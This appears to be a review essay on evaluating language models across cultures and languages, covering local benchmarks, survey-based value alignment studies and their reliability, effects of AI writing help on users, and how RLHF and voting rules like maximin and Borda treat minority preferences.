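Benchmarks increasingly start from local sources. The core questions in *KyrgyzLLM-Bench* (2026), for example, were written in Kyrgyz and have been tried on 26 models. For *MSQA* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues had native speakers of 11 languages write 1,064 questions about local history, customs, beliefs, expressions and cultural products. The team tested 21 models on these questions in the summer of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 68.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.6. The models ranked very differently on SimpleQA, an English test of the same type.

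These scores don't show how often a model would mislead an ordinary user in Thailand or Korea, because the question writers deliberately made the test hard. The team flagged a question for review, and sometimes replaced it, if any of three models answered it correctly more than three times in five. Gemini 3.1 Pro also marked the answers. It only had to check them against a key, but a different marker would have been more reassuring.

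The ranking also depends on how much worse a wrong answer is judged to be than no answer. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to answer 38.8 per cent of the questions and got 21.7 per cent wrong, while Gemini almost always answered and got 29.6 per cent wrong. Claude came seventh because the scoring formula penalises frequent refusals. For someone asking how to behave at a funeral, "I don't know" may be much better than a confident mistake. Local authors wrote the questions, but Chen and colleagues chose one formula for all 11 languages.

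Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, built a test from Indigenous cultural sources and had native speakers verify it. Most models showed little knowledge of Igbo culture even when questioned in English, and not significantly less when questioned in Igbo. Questioning them in Igbo mainly reduced the quality of their language and its fit with the social situation. Improving the models' Igbo would therefore not by itself correct their lack of knowledge about Igbo life. The researchers also found that multiple-choice questions let a model that only matches patterns appear to understand, and they recommend human judges as the standard.

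### Concepts and aims

Writing new questions doesn't help if the criterion suits only some cultures. In *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022) distinguish four ways cultures differ: how people phrase things, what they can assume others know, which subjects they care about, and what they are trying to achieve. In Polish, a polite offer of help can be phrased as a command, which would sound rude in English. Beer reviews are a standard test of whether a program can detect opinions, but they are useless where nobody drinks beer and may be offensive where religion forbids it.

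A common criterion can accommodate some of these differences. A developer can require politeness in both Polish and English, as long as Polish speakers judge the Polish. Differences in aims are harder to accommodate. Summarising programs are designed to produce brief text and translation programs to produce fluent text, but Hershcovich and colleagues point out that users may care more about whether they can understand a translation than about how smoothly it reads. If two communities want different things from a summary, local judges can mark both summaries accurately for brevity and still not measure what each community wants.

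Concepts also differ between languages: Danish *kop*, for example, can mean a cup or a mug. When people from several non-Western cultures chose concepts for a collection of labelled pictures, about a quarter of their choices had no match in WordNet, a large database of English words and meanings. Helm, Bella and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity and Language Technology*, explain how a design can erase such concepts. In South India, a speaker may have to choose among 16 words for a cousin, based on factors such as gender, age and side of the family, and choosing correctly is basic politeness. If a developer builds a multilingual dictionary by starting with English and adding equivalents, all 16 words end up under "cousin". A program that uses this dictionary to translate between two South Indian languages loses a distinction that both languages make. The translation score barely changes, since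 only one word in the sentence is wrong.

Helm and colleagues call this techno-linguistic bias and consider it a form of epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as holders of knowledge. It is easy to show that a database has lost a distinction, but much harder to show that speakers lose anything, because families still use all 16 words at home whatever the dictionary contains. Harm becomes more likely if people start to do much of their writing through such tools, though the team admits that such effects are difficult to identify precisely.

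One remedy is to organise the dictionary by concepts instead of English words. Koch and Giunchiglia (2026), in *Plurification in/of language technology*, describe the Universal Knowledge Core, which links each language's words to a shared set of concepts and can leave a gap where a language has no word. This would keep all 16 cousins, but someone still has to decide when words in two languages express the same concept.

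### Other things to judge

In 2020, Bird proposed that developers judge whole projects as well as the accuracy of their parts. His criteria amount to five groups of questions:

- How much of the money goes to Indigenous participants, can they keep the product going after the project ends, and how do they rate it themselves?
- Does the tool give the language a function of its own? If it only repeats what people already do in the dominant language, they will probably slip back into that language.
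- Does it help people do something together that matters in their culture, or does it only imitate human judgements?
- Does it expand what people are able to do and be? (Bird takes this idea from the economist Amartya Sen.)
- How does it produce its effect, for whom, and under what conditions?

Developers can't answer any of these questions with an error rate. But Bird wants them to ask the same questions everywhere, so he too has common criteria, though much more open ones. His second criterion may even conflict with what a community wants. Irish speakers are campaigning for Irish versions of services that already work in English. For many of them, this duplication is the goal, but it would count against the tools under Bird's criterion.

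*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) asks researchers to examine the cultural assumptions in every choice they make when testing a model, including what they test, how they score it and in what setting. It argues that most tests of culture are trivia quizzes, while the cultural assumptions in supposedly neutral tasks go unexamined. In Korea, for example, an email to a superior often begins with a remark about the season. A chatbot reply that opens with the Korean for "Good question!" is grammatical but sounds like an American speaking Korean. A test that checked only the information in the reply would miss this.

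They also cite research finding that Chinese and Japanese raters tend to choose the middle of a scale, while Americans readily give high marks. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace shared tests with local satisfaction scores. An average of 3.5 out of 5 in Osaka might mean greater satisfaction than 4 out of 5 in Ohio. Local ratings can show whether people in one place prefer the new version of a tool to the old one, but not whether they are better served than people elsewhere.

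Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, asked members of a community to design the checks themselves. They held four workshops on the island of O'ahu with 22 teachers from Hawai'i's public schools, which must teach Hawaiian language and culture and are also adopting AI quickly. One worrying example was ChatGPT's account of Captain James Cook, which described a friendly welcome, growing tensions and a tragic death in 1779. It left out Cook's attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. A marker with an answer key could have passed every sentence, because the problem was what the account omitted.

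The teachers wanted tools that would identify the sources behind an answer, show whether it reflected Western or Native Hawaiian accounts, and flag problems. Existing products can link a claim to a source, but these teachers also wanted to trace the source's genealogy, meaning where its knowledge came from and through whom, because genealogy is central to Hawaiian culture. Few outside testers would have thought to ask for this. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a community should carry out such checks together instead of leaving them to individual users. However, a small group of teachers on one island can't speak for all Hawaiians, and a design from a workshop may not work in a busy classroom.

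### A corpus that stays in one place

The usual criteria and local ones clash most clearly over Bird's recorded tours of Kabulwarnamyo. The tours grew out of the residents' custom of showing visitors around, partly to keep them safe and partly to stop them from disturbing sacred sites. When Bird asked Stuart Guymala for a tour in Kunwinjku, Guymala objected that Bird already knew the place, and Bird asked him to pretend otherwise.

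Bird then recorded the eight guides, seven men and one woman, one at a time. Dean Yibarbuk, an elder, approved the route, whose 18 stops included the open-air school, a spring, a dreaming site, the helipad, the solar panels and the founder's grave. At each stop Bird asked what it was or invited the guide to talk about it, and avoided questions that might expose a gap in the guide's knowledge. The tours lasted from about six minutes to over 23. The project paid the guides at the standard rate for cultural work, and one man asked to do his tour again.

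Afterwards, Bird repeated the recordings aloud phrase by phrase while Guymala corrected him, which taught him sounds that speakers barely pronounce in ordinary talk. He also transcribed all the recordings, which are deliberately incomplete, but newcomers are meant to listen to them on a phone where the guide was standing.

| Usual criterion for a corpus | Guided tours | Local criterion | Guided tours |
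|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Under two hours, eight speakers | People want to take part | All keen, whereas people had avoided earlier activities |
| Portability | Tied to 18 spots | Elders control what newcomers hear | Approved route, no secret knowledge |
| Open access | Private, for use only in the community | Newcomers turn to local people | Gaps prompt questions |
| Pure language | Kunwinjku mixed with English | Speech suits the learner | Guides adjusted to Bird's level |

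Most of the failures in the second column result directly from the successes in the fourth. Publishing the recordings would improve their openness score but break the agreement under which people made them. A longer corpus that explained everything would give newcomers less reason to talk to anyone.

The evidence of success comes from Bird, who designed the activity, belongs to a local family by adoption and was the only learner he describes in any detail. The guides' enthusiasm is good evidence that they liked the activity. It is still unknown whether later newcomers learn more with the recordings than they would from an ordinary tour, and by Bird's own fifth criterion somebody should find out. Such a test would measure the tool's quality, but it would make sense only in Kabulwarnamyo.

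### How to show that a language is badly served

Critics of common measures also need them. If every community judged its tools only by its own criteria, a company could answer any complaint by saying that standards differ. Speakers of a neglected language could say they were unhappy, but would find it hard to prove that speakers of other languages got better tools.

The best recent example is a test that combines a common rule with local knowledge. For *Vimarsha*, Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026) collected about 100 hours of speech in 22 Indian languages, and 133 annotators checked which spellings were acceptable. The test includes difficult, noisy clips from internet videos because clean recordings make speech recognisers look better than they are. OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe had an error rate of 35.8 per cent on the team's field recordings and 89.0 per cent on the videos.

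The team also broke the results down by district. In the southern state of Karnataka, the best recogniser had an error rate of 18.2 per cent in Hassan and 54.9 per cent in Koppal, further north. An average for Kannada, the state's main language, would have hidden this gap. Each figure is rough because there are only about six minutes of Kannada field recordings per district, but the error rates in two other northern districts, Gadag and Dharwad, were nearly as bad. People in Koppal now have evidence of poor service that nobody can dismiss as a disagreement over spelling.

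This suggests a compromise combining a shared minimum with local criteria. For every community that wants a recogniser, developers would publish its error rate on everyday speech, count all locally accepted spellings as correct, and report results by district and group of speakers. The community would then use its own criteria to decide whether the tool was worth having. In the river valley, the shared minimum would require the talking map to play the right recording at the right spot. The local criteria would require that it hide the burial sites and that visitors still go and talk to the old people.

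For the compromise to work, the published results need a way to record "not wanted", so that refusal doesn't look like neglect. Comparisons between languages also need a more reliable measure than word error rate, which long words distort. One option is to count how many callers to a clinic's automated phone line get the appointment they asked for. That doesn't depend on spelling or word length, but it assumes that people want to book by phone.

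With these changes, a shared minimum largely answers the objection for tools that people have asked for. It can't show whether a better phone line in one place is worth more than a talking map in another. Funders may also ignore the local part, because only the shared part comes as a number.

Local criteria can also be unfair. Hershcovich and colleagues warn that respecting a culture's values may conflict with protecting the people within it whom those values hurt, and they have no simple solution. They advise working with members of the culture, but the choice of members matters. If only people from the south of Karnataka drew up the list of acceptable Kannada spellings, a recogniser could lose points for correctly writing down what people say in Koppal.

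## Do today's language models carry one set of values into every language?

A chatbot can write faultless Igbo and still give advice that few Igbo speakers would give. Recent tests suggest that chatbots mostly share a lean towards the views of richer, less religious societies. Their answers change with the language, but seldom move reliably towards the views of its speakers. Small changes in wording can alter the measurements behind both findings.

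### How values enter a chatbot

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a collection of text, so it is more likely to express opinions that are common in that text. Much of that text is American. Hershcovich and colleagues give the example of C4, a collection of English web pages that leans towards US government sites and mainstream US media. The filters that removed obscene pages also removed a disproportionate amount of writing by and about minorities, including African Americans and LGBTQ+ people.

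Developers then train the model on raters' preferences, which depend on who the raters are. Oh and colleagues cite a study in which people from the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech, though all five countries use English. If a developer hires raters in only one of these countries, the chatbot will apply that country's threshold for hate speech everywhere.

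Rating habits differ between cultures, and if a developer averages marks out of five, raters who use only 3 and 4 influence the result less than raters who use 1 and 5. Asking people to pick the better of two answers avoids this problem but doesn't resolve the disagreement about hate speech. In 2024 Michael Ryan, William Held and Diyi Yang found that preference training improved models in several languages but also created disparities in how well the models matched opinion in different countries.

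Some developers also write principles for their models to follow. Anthropic, for example, has its Claude models criticise and revise their own answers according to a document it calls a constitution. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) speculates that principles about personal autonomy make Claude's advice more individualist. This is probably not the full explanation, because GPT-5.4, trained by a different company, gave almost equally individualist advice in the same study.

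### How researchers test for values

Most tests borrow questions from surveys of people. The most popular source is the World Values Survey, whose latest wave has 259 questions on subjects from religion to work. According to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), interviewers ask national samples these questions in native or dominant regional languages. Researchers give the same questions to a model and measure how far its answers are from people's.

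Suppose a question has four possible answers, from "very important" to "not at all important", and half of a country chooses the first and half the second. A model that chooses the first is on average half a step away, out of a possible three steps, so its distance is 0.17. A single answer can never score zero where people disagree. If the country were split evenly over all four answers, even the closest answer would be 0.33 away. Distances are therefore more useful for comparing models or countries than as absolute scores.

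Other researchers ask the model for advice on a dilemma or have it write about a political topic, which is closer to how people use chatbots.

Two early studies raised questions that researchers still ask. In 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues found that a model's answers to survey questions were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not necessarily bring the answers closer to those of its speakers. In 2024 Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave 19 models trolley problems in over 100 languages, asking whom a vehicle should spare. How well the models matched human judgements varied a good deal between languages.

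### Do the answers lean towards some countries?

Within Europe, today's language models do carry one set of values into every language. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek with 50,116 people in 30 countries who answered the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. They asked each model 47 questions in English, 20 times each, took its most frequent answer to each question, and kept only the questions that every model answered.

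The models' answers agreed most with those of people in Sweden and least with those of people in Bulgaria. Agreement was generally high in Scandinavia and central Europe and low in parts of the Balkans and the Baltic. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was modest (0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about half a point on a five-point question), but the pattern was similar across models, including the Chinese ones.

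Overall agreement is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.745 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.581, but Opus may have scored higher because it was more cautious. It tended to choose the middle of the scale, and on a five-point question the middle answer is never more than two steps from anyone's, whereas an answer at one end can be four steps away.

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested 12 models on ten survey questions, again in English. They placed the ten models that answered enough questions on a map that social scientists use to compare countries worldwide. One axis runs from concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. All ten models were in the self-expression half, including four from China. Their average position was close to what an earlier study had found for GPT models, near the English-speaking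 and Protestant European countries.

The other two models refused too many questions. Llama 3.1 would not rate whether homosexuality or abortion was justifiable under any of 30 wordings, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, would not answer a question on national pride. Developers teach models to avoid the questions on which countries differ most. Because of the refusals, Nguyen and Ahmad could not tell whether a model trained for Arabic speakers gives answers that lean towards Arab opinion.

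Jeripity Venkata's study of dilemmas has a serious problem, though its evidence seems more striking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash advised people from ten countries on matters such as arranged marriage and caring for parents. AI judges scored the 840 answers on a five-point scale, and the scores were 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers implied. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points.

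However, the study measures attitudes to gender with question 75 of the World Values Survey and obedience with question 31. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) uses the same wave of the survey and lists question 75 under trust in institutions and question 31 under gender equality. Unless the numbers are misprints, the study compared advice on women's careers with how much people trust an institution. Its figures for individual countries are therefore unreliable.

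### Does changing the language change the values?

Wedgwood and colleagues put 101 survey questions to four models in seven languages, covering 13 countries. They used each model's English answers as the baseline, then measured how far the answers moved and whether they moved towards local people's answers. In the table, a plus sign means the answers were closer to local opinion than the English ones.

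| Model | Movement when only the language changed | Change in closeness: language only | Change in closeness: user names a country | Change in closeness: model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.034 |

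Translation changed the models' answers by more than a tenth of the scale, but three of the four models moved slightly further from the answers of people who speak the language. The models did better when asked to predict what someone from the country would say, especially about religion. They evidently have some information about opinion in Egypt or India that they don't use when someone writes in Arabic or Hindi. Perhaps they shouldn't use it, since writing in Arabic doesn't mean that someone shares the views of most Egyptians.

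Models built for one region did no better. When Jais, an Arabic model, predicted the answers of people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, its predictions ended up further from those answers than the starting point was, while those of all four general models moved closer. Jais is small, so this may reflect its size more than its training text.

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages, including Thai and Swahili, instead of answering survey questions. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. A statistical classifier then measured where the model's neutral passages fell between its "for" and "against" passages. If they fell nearer the "for" side in Thai than in English, the model's version of neutrality differed between the two languages.

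Across about 74,000 passages, language accounted for 62 per cent of the systematic variation in the neutral point, and the choice of model for only 12 per cent. Someone who switches from English to Thai can therefore expect a bigger change than someone who switches between two companies' chatbots. But no language leaned the same way on every topic, and the pattern did not match known differences in cultural values. Differences between individual requests on the same topic in the same language, mostly in wording, accounted for 88 per cent of all the variation. Only the remaining 12 per cent was systematic, so language explains about 7 per cent of the total.

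Translation may explain part of even that effect. All the models received the same translated phrases, so an odd word choice in Thai would have affected them all. Swapping near-synonyms within one language moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language. Only an unusually uneven translation would produce the whole effect, but a second, independent set of translations would be a better check.

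The models did show one bias in every language, hedging more when they argued against a position than when they argued for it. An AI judge found 14.5 per cent of the for-and-against pairs uneven, mainly on gender, immigration and climate change, and usually in favour of the "for" side. Of the results in these studies, this bias is the closest to one set of values that models carry everywhere. Its size is uncertain, because another AI judge read the same pairs more strictly and found about 3 per cent uneven.

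Jeripity Venkata's data also allow a comparison of each model's advice in two languages, which doesn't depend on the doubtful survey questions. When users named their country, Claude's advice was slightly more family-minded in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was slightly more individualist. Each difference was about 0.14 points out of five. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. If language carried a culture's values, Claude and Gemini would probably not move in opposite directions.

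### Are these measurements reliable?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that many findings about a model's culture may reflect the design of the test. They gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Then they changed only the presentation, listing the options in reverse order or asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries, so reversing the options could make a model appear to move from one culture to another.

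They also found that a model that resembles a country on one or two cultural dimensions, such as individualism, may not resemble it on others. When they instructed models to answer as people from a particular country, the models' answers were about two to six times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. Averaging may explain some of that distance, because national figures smooth out individual differences, and a single real person would probably look erratic beside them too.

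In one example, Khan and colleagues retested an earlier finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. The earlier study had forced the model to choose. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o took it in every comparison. This undermines the claim that the model assigns fixed relative values to human lives, but it does not show that the model is unbiased. A developer might use it to rank cases in a system that allows no ties, where its forced choices would matter.

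How a model produces its answer can matter just as much. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small models 143 questions and measured the squared difference between their answers and those of people. When a Mistral model explained its reasoning and could vary its wording, it differed from Americans by 0.022, about as much as some Western countries differ from each other. When it always chose the most probable next word, the difference was 0.188, more than twice the difference between Germany and Iran (0.069).

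The version that matched Americans best also combined its answers in unusual ways. Among people, those who give religion a large role in society may also tend to hold certain views about mothers and work. The links between Mistral's answers resembled those in the American data much less than the links in any two of the six countries resembled each other. A model can therefore match a country's average answers while combining them in ways that its people would not recognise.

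Nguyen and Ahmad's study serves as a partial reply to Khan and colleagues. For each model and question, they added the variation between repeated runs to the variation between wordings, then divided the sum by the spread between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between runs + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question. Making the instructions friendlier or more combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other. But every model that could be placed on the map still leaned towards self-expression.

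These results are compatible because the ratio compares noise with the differences between models. If models cluster together, a little noise is enough to obscure which model is which, even though the whole cluster stays on one side of the map. It is reasonable to believe a lean that many models share over many wordings, but not that a particular model "is" Finnish. The passages that Amayuelas and colleagues collected show a similar pattern. Two halves of their data agreed closely on the overall pattern of languages and topics (a correlation of 0.93), but only weakly on any single combination (0.40).

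Khan and colleagues do not consider such tests fundamentally invalid, but they want researchers to announce their methods in advance and try to disprove their own results. Even stable survey answers may predict a chatbot's behaviour poorly. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites research that found only a weak correlation between the values models express when questioned and their behaviour in situations that test those values.

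### Does it affect the people who use them?

Experiments with users avoid much of this difficulty because researchers can compare what people write with and without a model's help. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for leave. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

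Indians wrote more like Americans when they used the suggestions. Their choices of food and celebrity changed, and they also began to describe their own dishes and festivals as an outsider might. Indians accepted 25 per cent of the suggestions and Americans 19 per cent, but Americans gained more speed. The experiment covered only writing in English, so we can't tell from it what happens when Indians write in Hindi or Tamil.

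In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American workers write in their own languages. Each worker wrote three emails to a supervisor, such as a request for a favour or a refusal of a task. They wrote the first alone and could use an AI draft for each of the other two. One draft was direct, and the other was full of apologies and indirect requests.

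Without help, the Japanese participants wrote more indirect and apologetic emails than the Americans. When given a draft, both groups shifted towards its style, and they shifted more when the style was foreign to them. This difference is partly expected, because a draft that already resembles what someone would have written can't change their writing much. Everyone wrote without help first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later emails, but neither would easily explain changes in opposite directions.

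The team chose the drafts that contrasted most in style, so the experiment shows how easily people can be swayed, not how much ordinary products sway them. All three models that supplied the drafts wrote more indirectly when the request was in Japanese, so chatbots may adapt their style to a language better than their opinions.

Neither experiment followed people long enough to show whether their values changed, or whether they kept writing differently without AI. A separate concern is that AI could make everyone's writing more alike, whatever their culture. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) summarises earlier findings that AI help can improve each person's work while reducing the variety across a group. This loss could be more serious for a small language, where a few hundred people using the same assistant might write a large share of all new text.

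### Why a country's average is a poor target

Nearly all these studies compare models with countries, which are a poor substitute for language communities. English, Spanish and Arabic each cover several countries in the work of Wedgwood and colleagues, and many countries contain hundreds of languages. A random survey of 1,500 Australians would include a Kunwinjku speaker only about one time in ten, and the interviewer would probably ask the questions in English. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) separates countries with one main culture from those with several, but it sorts them by how ethnically divided they are, so the country remains the unit of comparison.

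People within one country also differ widely. In Wightman's European data, the models agreed more with people who were well educated, financially comfortable or not religious. The gap between Protestants and Muslims was 0.051, more than half the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. A person's country explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation in how well they matched a model, about as much as 15 social traits together, or more. Differences in social make-up did not account for the differences between countries, so nationality matters, but country and traits combined never explained more than 43 per cent of the variation.

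Matching a country's average answer would be an odd goal in any case. If half the country answers 1 on a five-point question and half answers 5, a model that answers 3 matches the average but gives an answer nobody chose. Matching the majority answer would still leave out the minority. If 60 per cent of people think a daughter should give up a job to care for her parents, a chatbot that always says so will contradict the other 40 per cent. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) raises the related worry that a model may score well on group averages by treating everyone in the group as the same typical person.

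The majority may also be wrong. If most people in a country believe that men have a stronger right to a job than women, a chatbot that told a woman so would match local opinion but treat her unfairly. A developer who refuses to build that chatbot is relying on a value that most local people reject, and will need a better defence of that value than its popularity in the developer's own country.

Finally, surveys of people's beliefs do not measure what they want a machine to say. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) reports a global survey that asked about this more directly. Participants considered an inaccurate result more harmful than no result. In every country, more than 20 per cent said that there are aspects of culture generative AI should never represent, giving examples such as religious objects and language itself. For these people, a model that matched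 their culture more closely could make things worse.

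## Can one objective be designed to respect different values?

Developers can turn conflicting preferences into an objective by matching average opinion, counting votes, protecting whoever does worst, or giving different people different answers. An example with two communities and two answers shows how much the choice matters.

Ninety people belong to community 1 and want a chatbot to give answer A, such as a greeting by first name. Ten belong to community 2 and want answer B, such as a greeting by a kinship term. Each person gains 1 from the answer they want and nothing from the other.

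### From a hundred votes to one score

A developer asks each person to choose between the answers, pools the choices and fits a reward model. The standard kind, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives every answer a score and assumes that:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

Ninety per cent of the choices went to A, so the best fit puts A's score above B's by ln 9, about 2.2. The model would learn the same scores from a hundred people who all prefer A but press the wrong button one time in ten. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that fitting scores this way treats disagreement as noise around a single right answer.

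Next, the developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores without straying too far from how it behaved before. The whole procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In an idealised version of this last step,

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(k × 2.2)

where k is how hard the developer pushes for high scores. If the chatbot started with even odds, it ends up at 9 to 1 for k = 1, 81 to 1 for k = 2 and 729 to 1 for k = 3. Community 2 gets its greeting 10 per cent, 1.2 per cent or 0.14 per cent of the time. So a reward model that accurately records a 10 per cent minority can still produce a chatbot that hardly ever serves it. Some developers go further and replace the votes on each pair with the majority verdict before they fit the model, which removes community 2 from the data altogether.

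*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compares how well a group is served by a chatbot trained on a shared reward and by one trained only on that group's preferences. It proves that the shared reward leaves the group with a minimum shortfall, which grows as the group's share of the data shrinks and as its preferences become more unusual. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that training includes the usual penalty for departing from the original model. The paper calls this an impossibility result, but it only rules out serving every group as well as a model of its own would. No single way of answering could do that when groups want different answers to the same question.

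Their experiment shows the shortfall more directly. They had GPT-4 simulate two groups of users with conflicting preferences and varied the groups' relative sizes. When the groups were equal, a single reward model correctly predicted 67 per cent of the first group's choices and 70 per cent of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, the figures were 72 per cent and 42 per cent, the latter worse than chance. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also traces the neglect of minorities to averaging at this stage, though it too uses controlled data and groups fixed in advance.

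### Maximin, and a system that knows its users

Chakraborty and his co-authors propose training a chatbot by the maximin rule. They start with several reward models, assign each person to the one that best predicts their choices, refit the models and repeat until the groups stop changing. Then, at every step, they train the chatbot on whichever group is currently worst off.

In the two-community example, suppose the chatbot gives greeting A with probability p. On average, each member of community 1 gains p and each member of community 2 gains 1 − p. The smaller of these is largest when p is one half. Everyone then gets the greeting they want half the time, and the total gain falls from 90 to 50.

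The published tests are more favourable to maximin. In one, 80 per cent of the simulated users wanted a small model, GPT-2, to write positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced long, positive reviews, and maximin produced short, positive ones. A single review can satisfy both groups, but no greeting can satisfy both people who want only a first name and people who want only a kinship term. In a larger test, answers from the maximin model beat the original model's in 57.5 per cent of comparisons for one group and 60 per cent for the other. With ordinary training on a ten-to-one mix, the figures were 55 and 45 per cent. GPT-4 both played the users and judged the answers, and the test used only fifty prompts, so the method has been shown to work only on neatly defined, artificial groups.

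A system that can identify each user's community can do better than any fixed mix by giving A to community 1 and B to community 2. Everyone then gains 1, for a total of 100. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses a similar example with two equally common types of user. Any fixed mix of answers gives them an average of one half, compared with 1 when each type is served separately.

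### What if one community cares ten times as much?

If community 2's gains are multiplied by ten, so that B is worth 10 to each of its members, the shared answer with the highest total is now B, by 100 to 90. Maximin instead shifts toward A. The two communities do equally well when p = 10(1 − p), so the chatbot gives A with probability 10/11, because a 1/11 chance of B is now worth as much to community 2 as a 10/11 chance of A is to community 1.

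| Value of B to each member of community 2 | Rule | Answer given | Gain per person, community 1 | Gain per person, community 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest total, one shared answer | Always A | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| 1 | Maximin | A half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 1 | System knows its users | To each their own | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | Highest total, one shared answer | Always B | 0 | 10 | 100 |
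| 10 | Maximin | A ten times in eleven | 0.91 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 10 | System knows its users | To each their own | 1 | 10 | 190 |

The multiplication could mean two different things. Perhaps the wrong greeting is a small irritation in community 1 and a serious insult in community 2. If so, a developer who wants the highest total should switch to B. Or perhaps people feel the same as before, and community 2's gains have just been recorded in smaller units, as if one person counted in euros and another in ten-cent coins. Then both rules have changed their result for no reason. Telling these cases apart requires a common scale for the two communities' gains. Only the system that can tell which community a user belongs to gives the same answers in both cases.

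The rules also reward opposite lies. Community 2 benefits from exaggerating its gains if the developer adds up gains, and from understating them under maximin. If it claimed under maximin that B is worth only 0.1, it would get B ten times in eleven.

Economists have a well-known argument for adding up people's utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) sets out the theorem behind it, which John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that individuals and society both follow the standard axioms for choosing between risky prospects, that society is indifferent whenever every individual is, and that it treats people symmetrically. Then society must maximise the sum of individual utilities. But these utilities have no natural unit. If we multiply someone's utilities by ten, they still describe the same choices between risks. The theorem therefore supports adding utilities only once something else has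 fixed each person's scale.

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) offers a test for when this is possible. Utilities are comparable if we can express them all in one common unit. The paper's planner, who follows conditions like those of the economist Kenneth Arrow, then always maximises their sum. Money does not always provide such a unit. The paper describes a case in which adding up the money value of people's gains selects the wrong policy because those values have no common unit.

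The practical candidates for a scale all have problems:

- Setting everyone's best outcome at 1 and their worst at 0 would restore the original example, however deeply community 2 felt the insult.
- People could rate the answers or say what they would pay, but rating habits and wealth differ between communities.
- Reward models produce numbers that look comparable, but *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) finds that their scoring is often inconsistent when the language of the prompt changes. A gap of 2.2 in English may not mean the same as a gap of 2.2 in Igbo.

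If nobody else picks a scale, the developer picks one by default. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) distinguishes the ability to apply a rule from the authority to choose it. A chatbot may correctly add up scores or apply maximin when asked. But if someone asks it for the best greeting for all hundred people without naming a rule, and it answers, it has chosen the rule for them.

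### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that collecting more votes is not enough, in general, for a developer to avoid the problem. They study "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as which community they belong to.

They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The reward model learns to score that information low. Most users then avoid reading something slightly boring, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford college. This is the two-community example with the gains multiplied. The votes record which answer each person prefers,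 but not how much it matters to them.

Siththaranjan and his co-authors also find that a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule, if it has unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and can give any answer any score. An answer's Borda count is the average chance that people prefer it to another answer on the list. In the example, A has 0.9 and B has 0.1.

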